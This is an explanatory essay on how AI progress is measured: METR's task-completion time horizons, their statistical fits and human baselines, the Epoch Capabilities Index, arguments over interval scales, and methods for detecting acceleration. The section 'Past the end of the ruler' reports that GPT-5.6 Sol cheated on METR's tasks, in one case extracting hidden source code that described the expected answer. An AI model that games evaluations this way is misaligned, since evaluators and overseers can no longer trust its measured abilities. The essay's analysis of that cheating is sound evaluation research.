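The suite that METR (2026) calls Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest more than a day of continuous work. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five steps:

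1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the task against the clock. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 1 hour and one in 4, it is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. METR picks the software that will give the model its tools, using a small separate set of tasks.
3. The model attempts each of the main tasks six times.
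4. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated or ran short of tokens, and rescore them if necessary.
5. METR fits a sigmoid to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The sigmoid has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The constant a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how fast the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(horizon) = a / b.

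The same method gives a horizon for any other success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those figures imply that b is about 0.4, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. On tasks of nearly ten hours, the model would still succeed about 40% of the time.

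The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

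METR had used an older suite of 170 tasks until January 2026, and the change of suite shows how much the readings depend on the tasks:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) | 95% interval on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
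| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-4's measured time horizon fell by a third and GPT-5's rose by half, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so these values are not final.

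### The assumption of a straight line

METR's formula describes a task only by log₂(t), the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so it assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with that logarithm. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then be as big a step for a model as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the time by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's public data on 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that the data could bend:

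ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and the only restriction on its shape that matters here is that it can't fall as time increases. All 26 models share the same f and b, and differ only in a.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person 25 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

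A flat stretch also makes the reading less precise, for the same reason that a benchmark with a shallow slope is a poor guide to compute. Suppose that difficulty rises by 1 unit for each tenfold increase in time on the straight parts and by 0.2 units on the flat part. An error of 0.1 units in a model's estimated capability then changes its estimated horizon by a factor of 1.3 on the straight parts and 3.2 on the flat part.

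Nguyen and Fithian's second model also gives every task its own difficulty, which is the sum of three terms: f, one shared with similar tasks (METR groups its 228 tasks into 79 families), and one specific to the task. The model also allows for repeated attempts having similar outcomes. If attempts were independent, with the chances of success that the straight-line formula predicts, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than six attempts at different tasks, and the second model gives them less weight.

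A more flexible curve will nearly always fit existing data better, so the important test is whether it predicts new results. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted successes on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test. Keeping each family in one group stops a curve from benefiting from near-copies of the test tasks. They scored the predictions on twelve measures, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. One rule tests the 50% horizon directly by counting successes on tasks longer than the horizon and failures on shorter ones as equally bad misses.

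Both new models did better than the straight line on all twelve measures. This was a demanding comparison, because the straight-line version used the same b for every AI model and already predicted better than METR's original formula on eleven of the twelve. But the improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the result changes earlier time horizon estimates more than the latest ones.

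The second model also estimates each AI's capability directly, before converting it into time. Nguyen and Fithian put these capability estimates on METR's scale by choosing the zero and unit that fitted best. The rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the second model's own horizons did. METR's formula seems to have estimated capability well, because it uses an AI's results on all 228 tasks, but to have mislabelled part of the axis in minutes. The match does not show whether equal steps in capability are equal gains.

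Nobody has established why the curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that where the curve is flat but difficulties still vary widely, some other feature of the tasks might predict difficulty better than time does. They also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

### The people behind the times

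The precision of a task's human time depends on how METR obtained it. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had too few valid successes for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

Leaving out failed attempts may also distort the measured times. If slower workers tend to give up, the times of those who finish will understate how long a typical professional would take. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of testers was very small and drawn from METR's own circle.

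METR believes its times are too long in another respect, because the testers lacked the background that someone in the job would have. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

If every human time were 50% too long, every horizon would be too, but the ratios between models would stay the same. If only the estimated times of the long tasks were wrong, the top of the scale would be stretched or compressed, and recent progress would look faster or slower than it was.

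The test software also affects the measured horizon. METR changed its software at about the same time as its suite and ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Most of the differences across the five models could be due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software.

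### Past the end of the ruler

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails them. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where the success curve crosses 50% lies beyond the data, and a few extra successes can move it a long way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

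Cheating is a further problem. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR scores such runs, the model's horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

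Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate and counting it as success raises it. The range is as wide as 24-fold because the curve has a shallow slope. With b at 0.4, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply, rescoring that raised the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 73% would extend the horizon almost sixfold. None of the three values is a sound measure of ability. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly, and the highest includes credit for work the model did not do.

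Longer tasks would extend the range that the scale can measure, and METR has since added some. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that others are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the part of the scale that METR has added is the least certain.

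### The same hours on real work

A horizon applies to the kind of task it was measured on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons in other fields, including self-driving and the use of graphical interfaces. Nguyen and Fithian note that, for questions about videos, the time humans took had little relation to whether a model succeeded, so a horizon there would mean little.

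Real software work may also differ from METR's software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the two bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and apply METR's formula, the October figures give a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours. The lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's suite was already 11.3 hours in June. Success also depended on the kind of work, not only its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

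In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites company data of this kind as evidence that METR's chart greatly overstates how long a task AI can handle in real research. The gap between the two figures is large, but they are not strictly comparable because OpenAI estimated human times and success rates differently from METR. METR warns against applying its horizons to ordinary jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, and it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. An evaluator can use the horizon to compare models on well-specified software tasks, but would need a separate calibration to predict how they will perform in a particular workplace.

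### From a capability score to hours

Despite these limits, hours are easier to interpret than the units of a combined benchmark scale. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for a conversion. They took the models that had both a capability score and a METR horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them, chosen at random, and checked it on the rest. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

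Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Most single benchmarks accounted for less, with 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but only about ten models had been tested on it.

One unit of capability corresponds to a 40-fold increase in the horizon. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, both close to METR's values. It gives only 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 60 measured on the new suite, and 43 minutes for Claude Opus 4, compared with 101. METR's tasks are mostly programming, so the Claude models' particular strength in programming may explain the gap.

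The conversion also turns a rate of improvement into a doubling time. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. Ho and colleagues give the doubling time as roughly 5 months in their main text but about 4 months in a footnote, and the footnote's figure matches the formula.

Their forecast for October 2028 shows how fragile such conversions are at long range. They extrapolate to a capability score of about 4.4 and convert it to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Both are far longer than any task in METR's suite, so the forecast depends on a line fitted to tasks of minutes and hours staying straight for tasks of months.

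### From compute to hours

Ho and colleagues' formulas for compute and for the horizon combine into a power law, in which k is again the return to compute within one training recipe:

horizon ∝ compute^(3.69 × k)

With their average k of 0.168, the exponent is 0.62, so ten times the compute would make the horizon about 4 times longer. With the k of 0.12 they found for Llama 3.1, the exponent is 0.44 and the horizon would be about 2.8 times longer.

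Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the exponent at 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The agreement with Llama 3.1's figure is reassuring but partly expected, because both estimates use Llama 3.1.

They wanted to know what would happen to the horizon if developers could no longer increase their compute so quickly. Their argument starts from these premises:

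- The horizon depends only on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, and the amount of compute available for experiments sets the pace. New ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve.
- Training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute.
- From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and research compute grew at constant exponential rates.

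From the first premise, with all growth rates measured in logarithms,

growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

where e is the exponent that relates the horizon to compute. The second premise links the growth of algorithms to compute. If ideas get harder to find, a constant amount of experimental compute yields ever slower progress. Steady progress then requires experimental compute to keep growing, and the growth rate of algorithms settles at a constant multiple, r, of the growth rate of experimental compute. Since training and experimental compute grow together,

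growth of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so e must also have been constant, which makes the relation between horizon and effective compute a power law. If that power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The mathematics is sound, but much of the conclusion comes from the premises. Many things grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, including the number of researchers, and two things growing steadily together doesn't mean that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one consequence of their theory. Within a family of models that share algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope across families.

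Whitfill and colleagues used 30 data points from the two families, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Most of the horizons were converted from benchmark scores. The Llama horizons also included direct measurements on METR's tasks, though these were less careful than usual. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test. Correcting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data raised this to 95%. The slope flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right given that they studied only two families.

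The same equations give an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year for algorithmic progress. Its 95% interval is roughly 2- to 37-fold, so it does little to narrow the range of existing estimates.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, under which compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, it would arrive 7 years later than the trend suggests.

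The delay is longer at 80% because a model reaches that standard later, after more doublings at the slower rate. If the horizon doubled every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it, each of those doublings would add 7 months to the delay. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings behind its 50% horizon, which would add about 2 years.

The delay could also be longer than Whitfill and colleagues project. When they assume that the benefit of extra compute declines, as the flattening in their data suggests it might, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% grows from 2 years to 7.

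The second premise could make the forecast wrong in the other direction. It leaves out human and AI research labour, and so rules out the possibility that AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more compute. Accounting for human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But AI labour could grow much faster than a company's staff, and OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks. If such work speeds up algorithmic progress despite limited compute for experiments, the projected delays will be too long.

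## Do equal steps on these scales mean equal gains in capability?

Over the past few years, the leading models' METR time horizons have doubled every few months, so a graph of them in hours curves steeply upwards. Over the same period, their ECI scores have risen in roughly a straight line. Neither graph shows how fast AI is improving unless one unit means the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

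### Order, intervals and ratios

A thermoscope's readings form an ordinal scale because they only put temperatures in order, so any rising series of numbers could label its marks. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts of warming. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it also has a true zero, so 200 kelvins is twice the temperature of 100 kelvins.

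"GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4" is a claim about order, so it requires only an ordinal scale. "Progress slowed down this year" compares the sizes of two gains, so it requires an interval scale. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, and the ECI isn't one because its zero is arbitrary.

### One set of results, two curves

In Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, adding a fixed amount to a model's capability score multiplies its horizon by a fixed factor. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. A straight line in capability score is therefore an exponential curve in horizon, and most of the conflict between the graphs comes from this difference in units.

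The ECI's own equation has an exponential version too. If C is a model's capability and D a benchmark's difficulty, we can write h for e^C and H for e^D, and the equation becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (H/h)^α)

where α is still the benchmark's slope. Every predicted score stays the same, but when C rises steadily, h rises exponentially. No benchmark result could favour one version over the other.

Treating hours as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. Lewis (2026), in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and its successor Opus 4.6 (719 minutes). If hours measured amounts of capability, this one version update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the update was an advance of 1.3, compared with more than six between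 GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

Lewis suspects that the curve is exponential because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. METR's own engineers, for example, were about ten times faster than its testers at maintenance work on METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better guide to capability than the horizon itself. Lewis admits that the data fit equally well with the view that time is what counts.

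### Lewis's argument

Lewis does not think the ECI's straight line is right either. His argument has four premises:

- Claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale.
- Getting from a score to a capability takes two steps, from the score to the trait the test measures and from that trait to whatever we care about.
- Item response models get the intervals of the trait from the link function, the curve they assume between capability and score.
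- If each benchmark may have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

Epoch AI presumably accepts that an interval scale is needed, since it claims to have one. It describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

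Scores that are only loosely connected to capability can rank systems, but they can't show how much more capable one is than another. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better. The value of a higher success rate also depends on the task. An autopilot that gives the right control input 99% of the time is useless, while an AI system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would be extremely valuable.

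### The same scores through two link functions

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. We can convert the scores into capability with the usual sigmoid, or with a straight line that has the same slope at 50%:

| Rise in score | Gain in capability, sigmoid | Gain in capability, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
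| 88% to 95% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Progress was almost perfectly steady with the sigmoid but slowed by more than two-thirds with the straight line. A curve with longer tails than the sigmoid would show progress speeding up.

Both curves fit the scores that Ho and colleagues collected about equally well, so the benchmark data do not show which is right. Lewis notes that enough data can answer such a question in principle. Chess ratings, for example, once assumed a normal curve but now use the logistic one, because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For AI models, the two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where scores are least informative and faulty questions distort them most.

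Using several benchmarks makes the choice of curve matter less. Suppose the same four models also take a harder test with the same sigmoid, and score 8%, 18%, 38% and 62%. The last year's gain hardly shows on the first test but is the largest on the second. If we fit straight lines to both tests at once, the three yearly gains in capability are within a tenth of one another. This works as long as each model scores in the middle of the range on at least one test, because the straight line and the sigmoid nearly coincide there.

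Lewis agrees that switching to another common curve would change little in the broad picture. He points out that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so even a graph of ranks looks similar. But ranks measure distance poorly. If a company splits one large improvement into 100 small updates, its best model climbs 100 places instead of one. The high correlation is therefore evidence that the overall picture is robust, but not that the intervals between scores are right.

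### When each benchmark has its own curve

The harder test restored the intervals because its curve had the same shape as the easier test's. The ECI assumes that all its benchmarks have curves of the same shape, though their difficulty and slope may differ. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. He adds that some of Epoch AI's own plots of scores against the ECI look more S-shaped than others, and that the data are too sparse to identify each curve.

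If we don't assume a particular shape for the curves relating capability to benchmark scores, we can stretch any part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to compensate, without changing any predicted score. Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics, assumes only that each curve rises. It can rank test-takers but cannot measure how far apart they are.

This is the strongest part of Lewis's case, but it doesn't establish how large the distortion is. Many of the errors would cancel out if the curves differed at random, so a slowdown would look like steady progress only if the curves differed systematically, with those for harder benchmarks bending in a particular direction. Lewis suggests simulations to find out whether slight bends could produce this effect, or whether it would take bends so large that the actual scores rule them out. The second result would make the ECI's intervals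 much more credible.

More data of the usual kind would not settle whether equal steps mean equal gains. One reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that the index is more likely to be linear than the logarithm of the horizon, because it draws on a larger and more varied set of tests. Variety helps rank models correctly and reduces the influence of any one benchmark, but it also introduces more kinds of curve.

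People's impressions are not much help either. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, or that sparse data on early models distorted the fit. Lewis says the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there was no guarantee they would match people's impressions.

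### What goes into the benchmark

A benchmark's scale depends on which tasks its makers choose. Lizka Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes most benchmarks as grab-bags of tasks, scored by the fraction completed. If many of the tasks happen to be similarly difficult, a small improvement in a model can raise its score by 10 points, while a larger improvement elsewhere on the scale may add almost nothing.

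On a 300-problem version of FrontierMath, for instance, a model that suddenly solves 60 more problems gains 20 percentage points. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that 60 similar problems require. Someone would have to look at the problems to find out.

Vaintrob is most suspicious of a benchmark when nobody can say exactly what it measures, when its tasks are very mixed, or when there is no principled reason for selecting them. She doubts that combining benchmarks removes the distortions, because their creators tend to make similar choices. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

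She is less concerned about measures with natural units, and gives METR's horizons as one example. Lewis disagrees with her on this. An hour is a more natural unit than a percentage of an arbitrary set of problems, and "this model's horizon went from one hour to two" has a clear meaning. But a measure with a natural unit can still be non-linear in capability, as the comparison of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggests.

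Even the ranking of models is less certain than Lewis's argument might imply. In Vaintrob's example, one system solves about 40% of FrontierMath's easier problems and 20% of the hardest, while another solves 60% and 5%, so neither is simply better at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 15. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation will order a pair of models differently in nearly a quarter of cases. Most of these cases will involve models of similar ability, so models can still be ranked roughly.

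### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, object that item response models leave out the conditions under which a model succeeds. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which one measures by finding the force at which the glass breaks. To measure a capability, an evaluator would similarly need to know in what respect a task becomes more demanding and how the chance of success changes as it does.

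They illustrate the problem with the example of measuring the heat of a cup of tea using eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several tubes of unknown liquids with one mark each. If five of the eight respond, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea sets off more indicators, so the figure is related to temperature. But it also depends on which indicators happened to be available, and it gives no basis for measuring anything hotter than the tea.

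An item response model improves on the percentage by estimating how hard each task is. But it usually does so from the models' failures alone, so a task is hard because models fail it, and a model is capable because it passes tasks that others fail. Two tasks can have the same estimated difficulty for entirely different reasons. Estimates can also shift when new models join the comparison, although a model's capability can't depend on which other models someone tested. (Holding the difficulty of anchor tasks fixed limits the shifts, but does not explain why those tasks are hard.)

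Voudouris and colleagues propose starting from a hypothesis about what makes a task hard. For arithmetic, they suggest the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. The evaluator measures these features before testing any model, varies them systematically and records the success rate. The evaluator might find that a model is reliable up to eight steps, a result that doesn't depend on how other models perform. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a similar but broader method, which rates the demands of each task on 18 dimensions.

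METR's horizon already meets part of this standard, because METR measures or estimates how long each task takes humans separately from the models' results. An independent measure is also useful because it let Nguyen and Fithian test whether human time predicts difficulty, which is how they found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

The proposal would make scores easier to interpret, but it would not show whether equal steps are equal gains in capability. Going from 4 steps to 8 may be a larger or smaller gain than going from 8 to 12. The proposal also needs a good theory of what makes tasks hard, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't one for most of the capabilities people care about. For a whole programming job, it's hard even to list the features that affect difficulty.

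### Units from outside

Another response is to measure progress in effective compute, whose intervals are not in dispute. It has a true zero and meaningful multiples, so a new training recipe can be described as equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. But effective compute measures efficiency, and as Lewis points out, a model with ten times the effective compute of another isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

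Human time has the same limitation, and it is also only loosely related to economic value. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers went from showing a 20% loss of productivity with AI to showing a 20% gain, with many caveats about the second figure. Nobody could have worked out either productivity figure from the time horizons.

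Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because they are closer to what people ultimately care about. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, regardless of how much it increases "capability". But prices also depend on competition and habit, and effects on employment or output appear late. Extending a trend can also be unsafe even when its units are precise. One reader replied to Lewis that Anthropic's revenue, on its current trend, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

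### Odds of winning

Games have a ratio scale of their own. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength S, and

chance that A beats B = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

A player with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. The Elo ratings used in chess are the logarithm of this strength, rescaled so that a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

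An item response model with equal slopes has the same form, with questions as the opponents. On such a scale, each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. With the slopes Epoch AI gives, a gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

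In chess, where the aim is to win, the odds of winning are very nearly what we want to know, but in other settings they can mislead. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose her, so her strength at winning job offers will be many times his. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose between them almost at random, so their strengths will be nearly equal. The ratio of their strengths depends on how finely the employer can judge, even though the difference in productivity is 10% in both cases. Ratings based on people's votes between two models' answers have the same weakness, because a model with twice another's strength has 2-to-1 odds of beating it in a vote, but its answers need not be twice as good.

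### Which claims survive

Much of what evaluators do doesn't require equal steps on a scale to mean equal gains in capability. Choosing the better of two models requires only a ranking, and relabeling the capability scale doesn't change the predicted score on a benchmark. In a comment on *The length of horizons*, a reader defends METR's trend on similar grounds, as an observed regularity like the scaling laws. If the trend continues, it predicts when models will complete tasks of a given length on METR's suite, whether or not hours are linear in capability. The choice of scale does affect forecasts when it changes which line people extend, but evaluators will be able to tell which forecast was better from later models' results.

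The three positions below differ mainly over claims that compare the sizes of gains:

| Claim | The ECI is linear (Epoch AI) | Only order is secure (Lewis) | Capabilities need stated conditions (Voudouris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | For specified kinds of task |
| A model with this ECI will score about 60% on that benchmark | Yes | Yes | As a prediction, not a measurement |
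| The 50% horizon on METR's suite doubled | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those tasks |
| GPT-5 was a bigger advance than GPT-4 | Yes, if the estimates are precise enough | No | Only along a measured feature of tasks |
| AI progress was steady this year | Yes | No | Only along a measured feature of tasks |
| GPT-5 is twice as capable as GPT-4 | No | No | No |

Lewis does allow comparisons between very unequal gaps. People can tell that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, even without a unit of democracy. Similarly, the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was clearly larger than the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Whether a scale's steps are equal matters most when the gains are similar in size, as they usually are when people argue about whether one year's progress was faster than the last.

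## Can such a scale show that AI progress has sped up?

If AI systems take over part of AI research, progress could start to speed itself up. Developers and regulators would want to notice this within months, and a capability scale built from many benchmarks gives them a trend line to watch. Comparing the line's slope at different times only makes sense if equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in capability, which not everyone accepts. Even under that assumption, it is hard to tell a faster trend from a few strong models in a row.

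### Two lines that meet

Ho and colleagues look for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, T:

capability = c + a × t before T

capability = c + a × T + b × (t − T) after T

Here t is time in years, c is the starting level, a is the old slope and b is the new one. Ho and colleagues estimate T along with the slopes. They use only frontier models, meaning those that set a new high when they came out, and flag an acceleration if b is more than a set multiple of a, such as 2a.

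At first, only a few models determine the new slope. If the old line is well established and we know T, the standard error of b is

s / √(t₁² + t₂² + t₃² + …)

where s is the scatter of models around the line, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the new models, counted from the break. Suppose that s is 0.05 units, a value Ho and colleagues give as an example for their simulations, and that one frontier model comes out each month. After one month the error is 0.60 units a year, which is more than the leading models' usual gain of 0.55. After three months it is 0.16. A doubling of the pace would add 0.55 to the slope, so it should stand out by then.

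In practice nobody knows T, the time of the break. The fit can put the break anywhere, which makes it more likely that a short run of models that happen to be strong will look like a speed-up. With a single new model, scatter alone would make an unchanged slope look twice as steep about 18% of the time.

### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues tested the method on invented data, where they knew the truth. In a typical simulation, capability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. They generated scores for several hundred models on 30 benchmarks, tested each model on a quarter of the benchmarks, and dropped scores close to 0% or 100%.

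With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within 2 to 3 months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection about four times slower on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold speed-up was hardly quicker to detect than a doubling.

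The method's weakness is that it can detect a speed-up when there is none. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, this happened in 38% of cases on average, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

Ho and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate, so suppose the method catches 90% of real doublings, and that before looking at the data we thought there was a 10% chance of one. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real doubling, and 90 of those would set off the alarm. Of the other 900, 38%, or 342, would set it off too. Only 90 of the 432 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the probability from 10% to about 21%. The result for other false alarm rates is:

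| False alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it cuts the probability of a doubling to about a fifth of what it was. If we initially gave a doubling a 50% chance, an alarm would raise that to 70%, assuming the average false alarm rate.

Ho and colleagues describe their method as ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that is checked repeatedly as it comes in. Checking every month requires a stricter threshold than checking once, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

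### The bend of 2024

Applied to the real scores from 2023 onwards, the method placed a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This ratio is just below the threshold of 2, so strictly speaking the method did not signal an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

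The threshold is arbitrary, so a near miss means little by itself. The evidence for a real change is stronger than it would be for a newly detected speedup, because it rests on more than a year of later models rather than two or three months. Epoch AI has since repeated the comparison with data up to December 2025 and again found that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024. This helps check whether the faster pace lasted, but it isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same method and mostly the same scores.

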